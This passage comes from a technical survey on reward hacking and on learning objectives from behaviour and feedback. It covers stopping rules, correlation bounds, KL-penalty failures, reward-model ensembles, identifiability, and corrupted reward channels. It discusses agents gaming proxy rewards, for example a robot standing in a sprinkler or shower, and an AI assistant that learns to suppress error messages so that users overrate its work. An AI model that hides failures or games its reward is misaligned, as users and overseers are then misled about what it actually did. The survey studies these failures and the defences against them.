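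The rule is pessimistic because it is designed for the worst case among all true rewards within the angle. If an owner cared only about cushions, their true reward would also be 45 degrees from the proxy, but full optimisation would give them 6 and the rule would give them 2.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea on small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment's size and type. The loss was smaller when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small.

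The 19.3% figure includes falls of any size, even those that leave the agent better off than at the start. It also comes from random rewards in artificial environments, so it is not an estimate of how often proxies written by people fail.

Outside such tests, θ is hard to know. If the designer sets it too high, training stops earlier than necessary but remains safe, whereas if it is too low, true value may fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the data used to learn the reward, or from an expensive but reliable source such as expert judgement. The rule also needs the visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

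### Penalising drift from a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use a correlation instead of the angle. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the situations and actions that a reference policy encounters. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. Under this definition, the proxy can be wrong by any amount in situations the reference policy rarely or never reaches.

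Their guarantee depends on how far the new policy's visits have drifted from the reference policy's. They measure drift by the *χ² divergence*,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\bigl(\mu(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)},$$

where μ and μ_ref are the two occupancy measures. It becomes very large when a policy often does something that the reference policy almost never does. The guarantee is

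$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

with both gains measured from the reference policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy.

This holds because the proxy is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and drift can raise its average by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ². Any proxy gain beyond this must come from the true reward.

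In the chatbot example, the correlation is about 0.9998, so √(1 − r²) is about 0.02. If the chatbot always produces the bad string, the proxy rises by 19 standard deviations, but √χ² is about 1,000, so the penalty is 20. The bound then allows a true loss of about one standard deviation, and the true value does fall by that much, from 5 to 0. For the quantiliser with q = 0.01, the proxy gain and √χ² are both about 1, so the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.98 standard deviations.

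The guarantee rules out net harm when the proxy gain per unit of √χ² exceeds √(1 − r²). This is the same kind of test as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, because if r is the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is its sine. The two tests measure distance differently, with the χ² version giving more weight to changes in rare behaviour.

We can also use the bound to calculate how strongly a proxy must correlate with true value for a given amount of selection to be safe. For a single choice with normally distributed proxy scores, a quantiliser that keeps the top 10% is guaranteed to do at least as well as its base if the correlation is above 0.81. Keeping the top 1% requires a correlation above 0.96. Unlike the results for independent error, these thresholds hold however the error depends on true value.

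The bound has three limits. It applies only to policies that stay within the situations the reference policy sometimes visits and the actions it sometimes takes. It depends on a correlation that designers can only estimate. And a policy identical to the reference satisfies it, because that policy does no net harm even though it improves nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues write that a true improvement is difficult to guarantee in general.

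They turned the bound into a training method that subtracts a drift penalty from the proxy, and compared it with the penalty that chatbot developers normally use. That penalty is based on the *KL divergence* between the actions of the two policies,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

averaged over the states that the new policy visits. The results below are true reward, where higher is better.

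| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

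The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and the insulin proxy prioritised saving money. The chatbot's proxy was a small reward model, and a larger one served as the true reward. The tomato-watering robot earned proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, because every tomato looked watered from there.

Training without a penalty did net harm in every task. Insulin dosing shows why it matters whether the penalty applies to actions or to the states the policy visits. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. A penalty on visited states detects the change in glucose. For a chatbot that answers a single question, the two penalties are equivalent.

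### Follow-ups to the correlation bound

The table gives each penalty its best strength, and the experimenters found that strength by looking at the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that nobody can do this when the true reward is unknown. Their own method trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. If g is the proxy gain, they prove that

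$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

With r = 0.9, g = 1 and χ² = 1.2, this guarantees a true gain of 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 0.58 from the earlier bound. But a little algebra shows that, when the proxy gain is positive, the two bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, so the new one guarantees a larger improvement without certifying any additional policy as safe.

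Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the earlier method sometimes entered situations the reference policy never visits, where neither bound holds. The method estimates drift with a neural network that had been trained too little, and training it longer reduced these visits. In their tests, the worst-case method beat the earlier one on worst-case reward, which it optimises, and remained competitive on true reward. The worst-case method still needs a value for r. A value that is too low only makes the policy more cautious, but one that is too high invalidates the guarantee, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

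Another approach is to correct the proxy where it fails. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a loop that trains a policy on the proxy, asks people to compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, and learns a correction to add to the proxy before the next round. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy overrated.

The proof that the final policy is no worse than the reference policy assumes that the training loop converges, meaning that a round of training produces the same policy as the round before. At that point, people have already compared this policy with the reference policy, and the corrected reward matches their judgements. Since the policy is optimal for the corrected reward, those judgements cannot favour the reference policy overall. The proof also assumes that people judge without error, compare every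 pair of possible runs, and judge a run by how far its choices fall short of the best ones.

The guarantee covers only the final policy and the reference policy, not what a stronger optimiser might find later. In the experiments with simulated judgements, longer training on the repaired reward did no damage in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance in the insulin task eventually got worse.

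### When a KL penalty fails

Chatbot developers commonly train a model to maximise its average proxy score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy for this objective has a simple form. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer y by an exponential weight and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{U(y)/\beta},$$

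where U is the proxy score. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

Because of the exponential, lowering β can make the penalty fail abruptly. In the chatbot example with β = 10, the bad string appears in about 1% of answers and the true value is 7.2, up from 5. With β = 5, the string appears in 99% of answers and the true value is 0.08. Without the string, it would have been 8.8.

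Kwa and colleagues prove a more general failure. If the proxy score has a heavy tail under the starting policy, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. This policy almost always acts like the starting policy but very rarely produces an output with an enormous score.

Suppose a score has a power-law tail, exceeding any x above 1 with probability 1/x³, so that its average is 1.5. A policy can raise the average to about 16.5 by choosing scores above a large threshold t with probability 10/t.

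| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | Average score | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 16.4 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

As the policy uses more extreme outputs, it needs them less often, and its KL divergence goes to zero. With an exponential tail instead of a power law, the same method would still require a KL divergence of about 10, because extreme scores are much rarer. The χ² divergence stays clearly above zero even with a power-law tail, because when the score's variance is finite, as it is here, a policy with a small χ² divergence cannot raise the average much.

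When true value has a light tail, a policy whose KL divergence is close to zero can't raise true value much, even if its proxy score is arbitrarily high. This lack of improvement isn't net harm in itself, but the theorem sets no lower bound on true value, so it doesn't rule out rare outputs bad enough to cause net harm.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether training would find these policies. Kwa and colleagues note that they are only one of many families with high scores, and think training would more likely let the KL divergence grow, in which case true value might improve. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value. The most efficient way for the system to raise its score could then be to make its rare exploits more extreme and let the quality of its ordinary answers decline.

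With light-tailed error that is independent of true value, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit, provided true value itself has no upper limit. The exponential weight shows why. If U is the sum of true value V and error X, then

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} \times e^{X/\beta}.$$

Because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true value V, which is the same as if the system had optimised V directly with the same β.

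This requires the averages of e^{X/β} and e^{V/β} to be finite. They always are when the tails of X and V thin faster than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution do. Kwa and colleagues also count an exactly exponential tail as light, but with such a tail the average is infinite when β is too small, and no best policy exists. Their theorem therefore needs a slightly stronger condition than it states.

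### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) with each model, and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with Starling. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts were close to normally distributed, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

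Random samples give little information about one-in-a-million outputs, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm designed to find adversarial inputs. The chatbot was extremely unlikely to produce the best sequence the search found. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.026 in average score. An optimiser could gain far more at the same KL divergence by selecting ordinary high-scoring answers.

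This is good evidence that the trick in the theorem would not work against Starling, though the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It doesn't show that a KL penalty makes the model safe. In the chatbot example, scores never exceed 100, so they have no heavy tail, but true value still collapsed under a penalty with β = 5.

### When averaging reward models helps

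Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for how much true reward a system loses by optimising a proxy instead of the true reward under the same KL penalty. The error appears in the formula through the factor e^{error/β}, and they conclude that the loss grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

That describes the worst case, and the actual loss may be smaller. The loss can never exceed the difference between the best and worst true rewards. If the error is independent of the true reward, the formula gives a loss of zero, however large the error.

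They also prove a bound based on average error. For bounded rewards, the loss is at most the root-mean-square error under the starting policy, multiplied by the standard deviation of the true reward and by a constant that depends on β. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, this constant is at most e^{2/β}/β. When β is 1, that limit is about 7, so a low average error guarantees a small loss. When β is 0.1, it is about 5 billion, which makes the bound useless for any realistic error.

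The formula uses only samples from the starting model, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest comparing candidate reward models before any training by checking them against a trusted score on those samples. In their experiments, fewer than 1,000 samples per question were typically enough to estimate the gain in reward. But this check misses any error that doesn't appear in the samples. In the chatbot example, 10,000 samples have only a 1% chance of including the bad string. If they don't include it, the formula estimates the true value at β = 5 as 8.8 instead of 0.08.

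Developers can also reduce the error itself by training several reward models and averaging their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the result of optimising the average of n models approaches the result of optimising their long-run mean, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. If the models' errors cancel out, that mean is the true reward and the loss disappears. Averaging more models does not remove an error they all share.

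Suppose one of the chatbot's ten reward models overrates the bad string by 100. The average overrates it by 10, which gives it the same score as a good answer, and even with β = 5 the string almost never appears. If all ten models overrate it by 100, averaging doesn't reduce the error.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found in experiments that averaging reward models, or combining them in similar ways, reduced over-optimisation. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text) than when they differed only in the final stage. But some forms of reward hacking persisted even in the more varied ensembles, because all the models made similar mistakes. Liu and colleagues likewise found that an ensemble improved a chatbot's true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

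## Can behaviour or feedback reveal the true objective?

A designer who cannot write down the true objective can try to learn it by watching people act or by asking them which outcomes they prefer. Limited data cause errors, and a learned reward with a low average error can still lead to high regret. But even unlimited data usually fit many different reward functions, a problem researchers call *unidentifiability*. How much this matters depends on whether those functions favour different actions.

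*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the agent behaves optimally and finds that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions the extreme case of a constant reward, which makes all behaviour optimal and so fits anything an observer might see. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. This rule excludes constant rewards, but it is a heuristic and may not select the true reward.

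### Rewards that differ without disagreeing

Some differences between reward functions are harmless, and designers learned to recognise one kind while adding bonuses to speed up training. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) shows how a bonus can go wrong, using a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back costs 1. The bicycle can then gain 1 point per round trip by going forward and back forever, and without discounting this eventually beats the 100 points for arriving. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles near the starting point.

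Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to add a bonus safely. Their method is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ(s) is the *potential* of state s. In the bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, so a step back now loses the 3 points that the step forward gained. Over a whole run, the added rewards come to

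$$\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr) + \bigl(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr) + \bigl(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\bigr) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The terms cancel in pairs, except for −Φ(s₀) and, after n steps, a remainder γⁿΦ(sₙ). If γ is below 1, this remainder shrinks to zero as n grows. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state.

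We can check this on the robot that moves between rooms A and B with γ = 0.5. Let A have a potential of 0 and B a potential of 2.

| Step | Original reward | Added reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| B to A | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 |

The four fixed policies had returns of 1, 1.2, 3.3 and 5. With the new rewards, their returns are 0, 0.2, 2.3 and 4. Each return is lower by 1, which is the average potential of the two equally likely starting rooms.

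The two reward functions rank all policies the same way, even though the original gives a reward of 2 for moving from B to A and the new one gives none. A designer who learned the new one by mistake would therefore lose nothing, and the same holds for any ambiguity that preserves the ranking of policies, so such ambiguity creates no loophole.

The cancellation does not depend on the transition probabilities, so potential shaping is safe in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential shaping or multiplication by a positive number can lead to a worse policy.

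### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. They then asked whether this ambiguity matters for a given use. It is harmless if every remaining reward function gives the same answer.

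Some of their results concern people who are *noisily rational*, meaning that they make mistakes but make costly mistakes less often. In the standard model, a person who compares two runs with returns G₁ and G₂ prefers the first with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(G_1 - G_2)}},$$

where a higher β means fewer mistakes.

| Data | What unlimited data leave open | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
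|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of an optimal expert who uses every best action | Any change that keeps the same best actions | Yes |
| Behaviour of a noisily rational expert | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards for steps that never occur | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of whole runs | All of the above for noisy comparisons, positive scaling, and sometimes more | Not always |
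| Comparisons of gambles over whole runs | The same as for noisy comparisons, and positive scaling | Yes |

Noisily rational behaviour reveals the reward function except for changes made by shaping and redistribution (moving reward between an action's possible results while keeping its expected reward the same). In a fixed environment, these changes never affect the ranking of policies, so an optimiser cannot exploit the remaining ambiguity.

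Optimal behaviour reveals less. In the two-room example, the best policy is to switch rooms at every step. A learned reward of 1 for switching and 0 for staying explains this policy perfectly, but it ranks "always choose A" above "always stay put", while the true reward ranks them the other way round. The two rewards are therefore a hackable pair, even though fully optimising the learned one finds the best policy. Skalse and colleagues note that real training may stop before reaching an optimum, so designers may want to preserve the whole ranking of policies.

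Mistakes can make comparisons more informative. Suppose a delivered mug is worth 1, a mug left on the table 0 and a broken mug −5. Someone who never makes a mistake always prefers delivering the mug to leaving it, and leaving it to breaking it. When each comparison involves one mug, their answers would be the same if a broken mug were worth −20. But if carrying a mug has a 10% risk of breaking it, carrying is worth 0.4 in the first case and −1.1 in the second, so it is better than leaving the mug only in the first. With noisy answers, the designer can use the frequency of mistakes to estimate how large the difference in value is. This works only if the noise follows the assumed formula and the designer has enough data to measure rare mistakes.

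### When the environment changes

Redistributing reward among outcomes stops being harmless when their probabilities change. Suppose a robot learns from a noisily rational expert in a kitchen where carrying a mug succeeds 90% of the time. The expert's behaviour reveals that carrying the mug is worth 0.4 more than leaving it. The true reward, 1 for delivery and −5 for breakage, gives this value, but so does a reward of 0 for delivery and 4 for breakage, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 both equal 0.4.

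In that kitchen, both reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The robot then moves to a kitchen with a slippery floor, where half of the mugs break.

| Reward function | Carrying, original kitchen | Carrying, slippery kitchen | Leaving the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 1 for delivery, −5 for breakage | 0.4 | −2 | 0 |
| Learned: 0 for delivery, 4 for breakage | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |

A robot that optimises the learned reward will carry every mug, losing 2 points of true value each time compared with leaving the mug alone. It does net harm even though the reward function was a perfect proxy in the kitchen where the robot learned it.

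Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors have no limit. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between two environments, redistributing reward among its outcomes in the first can give the action any expected reward in the second. For example, a reward of −24.5 for delivery and 224.5 for breakage also fits the expert's behaviour and makes carrying worth 100 in the slippery kitchen. The true loss stays at 2 per mug, because carrying the mug is the worst the robot can do.

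The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on the result of an action. If they depend only on the current state and the action, redistribution is impossible, but shaping can lead to wrong choices when the environment changes. Suppose the two-room robot learned shaped rewards of this kind and the door jams while it is in B. The original reward gives 2 for trying to leave and 1.2 for staying, but the learned reward gives 0 and 0.2, so the robot wrongly stays. Shaping had deducted 2 for leaving and 1 for staying, and the larger deduction for leaving was correct only while leaving took the robot to A.

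Asking people to compare results can prevent the problem in the kitchen example. Noisy comparisons of delivered and broken mugs would show that breakage is worse, which the expert's actions did not show.

### Observing the same agent under different conditions

Another remedy is to watch the expert in more than one environment. In the slippery kitchen, a noisily rational expert's behaviour reveals that carrying a mug is worth 2 less than leaving it. If d is the reward for delivery and b the reward for breakage, we now have two equations:

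$$0.9d + 0.1b = 0.4, \qquad 0.5d + 0.5b = -2.$$

Their only solution is the true reward, d = 1 and b = −5.

Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for noisily rational agents, which maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. In their setup, reward depends on the state and action, so n states and k actions give nk unknown rewards. The agent's behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one potential for each state. In the two-room example, there are four unknown rewards and behaviour supplies two independent numbers, so the potentials of A and B remain undetermined.

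Rewards are hard to infer from behaviour because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for what the action makes possible later. Cao and colleagues show that observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can separate these motives. The reward is then known up to an added constant, which does not affect the agents' choices.

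The shaped two-room rewards show how a second discount factor helps. Nobody can distinguish them from the original rewards when γ = 0.5, but the bonus no longer cancels when γ = 0.9. It then amounts to correct shaping plus a penalty of 0.8 for every choice of B, so an agent with the shaped rewards would choose B less often than one with the original rewards.

Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an optimal agent's behaviour in several well-chosen environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to scaling and an added constant. In 2021, Kim and co-authors studied a single environment with a deadline. Behaviour just before the deadline mostly reflects immediate rewards, while earlier behaviour also reflects future ones, so the two together can sometimes identify a reward that does not change over time. Cao and colleagues extended this result from deterministic environments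 to ones that involve chance.

Even when the reward can be identified in principle, estimates of it may be unreliable in practice. If the two environments are nearly the same, a small error in estimating the agent's behaviour causes a large error in the estimated reward. However, a designer may not need the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer to new environments if the transition matrices of the training environments are linearly independent, even when the reward remains partly ambiguous.

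Two other recent papers extend the negative results. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for very general state and action spaces, noisily rational behaviour in one environment identifies the reward only up to shaping and changes to the reward for events that never happen. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games in which one player responds to another. In these games, observing one fixed pair of policies may not reveal the responding player's reward, or even a reward that reproduces that player's best responses.

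### When the demonstrator may be irrational

These identification results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. People forget, procrastinate and misjudge risks in systematic ways, so an observer must infer both what they want and how they go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer cannot separate the two using behaviour alone.

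They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning. At least three descriptions fit:

- The person likes coffee and chooses what they like.
- The person dislikes coffee and always chooses what they like least.
- The person has no preferences and drinks coffee whatever the reward.

A rational planner with reward R behaves like a perfectly anti-rational planner with reward −R, because maximizing R is the same as minimizing −R. An indifferent planner can produce any policy because it ignores the reward, so every reward function is compatible with every policy.

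Observing the person in more environments does not help, because the rational and anti-rational agents behave alike in all of them. If an AI system infers that the coffee drinker wants −R and competently pursues it, the system will do what the person wants least.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and show that this does not solve the problem:

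1. Any planner and reward that fit a policy also produce it, by applying the planner to the reward. A program for the pair is therefore nearly a program for the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into an indifferent planner with zero reward. A few others turn it into a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else.
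3. These uninformative descriptions are therefore among the simplest ones available.

Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few instructions, so the opposite reward function is about as simple as the original. A strict preference for shorter programs might still favour one sign by a small margin, but which sign depends on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic description of a person is more complex than the uninformative ones. It would have to record the size of every bias, even the effect that the last digits of people's social security numbers have on how much they will pay for goods. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part is a conjecture, and the result about opposite rewards does not depend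 on it.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. A weak one may be enough to exclude the worst errors. If we assume that people usually choose drinks they like when the choice is easy, we can reject the explanation that the coffee drinker is anti-rational and use the person's easy choices to study mistakes in harder ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one method that starts by assuming noisy rationality, then adjusts its model of the planner to fit systematic errors.

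The theorem shows that someone has to supply assumptions about human rationality, and a wrong assumption can produce a wrong reward. It does not show that reasonable assumptions are unavailable.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Chatbot developers rely more on comparisons than on demonstrations. If people see everything that happens and are noisily rational in the way the developer assumes, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every run up to an added constant, and therefore the best policy. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what changes when people see only part of a run and have to guess the rest.

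In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The user sees only a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages. If it does, a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as no attempt.

Suppose the drivers are worth 1 to the user, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, a visible failure subtracts 5 and a hidden failure subtracts 6. The installation succeeds half the time. When the log mentions only the drivers, the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped there or hidden a failure. The user therefore estimates the outcome's value as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 of a visible failure.

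| What the assistant does | True value | Value as it appears to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Standard training on the user's comparisons would teach the assistant to hide errors. This leaves a shortfall of 0.5, though the assistant still does better than if it had stopped after the drivers. If r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure, hiding looks better than honesty whenever the user thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r). Here r is 1, so the user would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure for honesty to look better.

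Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better than the reference policy and makes people overestimate its value more. The definition does not require any intention to deceive. They call it *overjustification* when a policy makes people underestimate its value less than the reference policy does, but has lower true value. For example, if a user distrusts a silent log, the assistant may learn to prove that an installation worked by printing pages of detail the user does not want.

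They prove that these are the only two ways for such training to go wrong when what people see depends only on what happened, without random variation. Suppose training prefers some policy to the truly best one. Its apparent value is then higher and its true value lower. Because

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation},$$

the policy must increase overestimation, reduce underestimation, or both. The theorem describes what a failure must look like. Whether training fails at all depends on people's beliefs, and a sufficiently suspicious user in the CUDA example would get the honest assistant.

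A developer who knows what people see and believe can account for it when interpreting their feedback, but may still be unable to recover the true objective. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely, their feedback reveals only the average of the two cases' values. The true values are 11 and 11, but values of 111 with errors suppressed and −89 without would produce the same feedback. A system that learned the incorrect values would hide errors even though its developer knew what the user saw and believed.

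Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity changes the ranking of policies. The harm depends on how much the user minds hidden failures. With r = 1, the assistant loses 0.5, as before. With r = 10, hiding errors has a true value of −1.5, a net harm because it is worse than stopping after the drivers.

In other cases, a correct model of the user removes the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the model then lead to only small errors in the learned return. They also tested the approach with simulated users in four small cases. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, while training with the correct model of the user found it in three, though according to their theory one of those successes was luck. Applying this to real people would require knowing their beliefs about complicated events. The analysis also assumes a single evaluator with fixed values, so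 it does not address disagreement among people.

### Corrupted rewards

The reward signal can also be wrong in some situations. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot which finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In the paper's model, each state has a *corruption function* that turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes.

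Their "no free lunch" theorem applies when the true reward can take any value between 0 and 1 and any corruption is possible. They compare agents by *worst-case regret*, the largest amount of true reward an agent could lose in any possible world. They prove that no agent's worst-case regret is less than half that of the worst agent.

The proof pairs every world with a mirror world. A state with true reward x in one world has true reward 1 − x in the other, and the corruption functions make the observed rewards identical. An agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. If the best policy earns 1 per step in each world, the agent's two regrets also add up to 1 per step, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

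This means the robot's high reading in the shower might be false, but so might its reading from baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward.

A second theorem is more worrying because it holds even when only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high rewards. In some sets of possible worlds, the agent's worst-case loss still approaches 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the loss approaches 0.9 out of a possible 1. This happens even to an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, because it cannot check which readings are false.

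The agent cannot check whether a reward reading is false because it learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. If a robot gets a false reading in the shower, it has no other evidence about the shower to compare it with. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent learn about a state while in a different one. For example, a person might evaluate a recording of the robot in the shower and send the result when the robot is in another room.

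Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either observation could be false, so the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). With decoupled feedback, the agent receives a report from each state on the rewards of both. If both reports are (0, 1), they must be correct, because otherwise both states would have to be corrupt.

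Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward exactly if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With three corrupt states, seven reports are enough, since at least four of them are correct and a majority vote gives the right answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent's average regret per step goes to zero under these conditions.

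This guarantee holds only if corruption is limited. If every state could be corrupt, the agent could not distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which all the reports are wrong in the same way. Such a limit is plausible for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the robot is, but less so for human misjudgements, because a person may overrate something wherever the robot is.

### From ambiguity to gaming

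These theorems show that data alone often cannot determine the true objective, and that some objectives consistent with the data would be harmful to optimise. They do not show that a learning system will adopt a harmful one. Whether it does depends on the system's built-in assumptions, the environments in which it learns and the environment in which people use it. If all the objectives consistent with the data rank policies the same way, it does not matter which one the system adopts.

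A system also does not have to commit to a single objective. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for methods that act conservatively when several objectives remain possible. The robot that learned in the first kitchen has learned that carrying a mug there is worth 0.4, but it cannot infer from this what carrying one across a slippery floor is worth. If it adopts the reward function that gives 4 for breakage, it will carry the mugs and break half of them. If it instead considers every reward function that fits its data, it can leave the mugs on the table and ask, which earns more true reward than carrying them.

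## Can a faithful objective be written down, and how much information would it take?

For any behaviour a designer might want, some reward function makes that behaviour optimal. Skalse and colleagues prove this in one line for stationary policies. The reward is 0 for each action the desired policy sometimes takes in a given state and −1 for every other action. The desired policy always earns the maximum reward, so no other policy can beat it. If the desired policy is deterministic, any policy that departs from it in a state it visits does strictly worse.

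Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had already made a similar argument for agents with a memory. Let H be the set of histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as its user intends. Every few steps, the reward function gives the agent a reward if its history so far is in H. They write that aligned behaviour is then optimal as long as H is not empty, but the argument needs a stronger condition, that some policy is certain to stay within H. If H excludes histories with broken mugs, a robot that drops one mug in ten however carefully it moves has no such policy.

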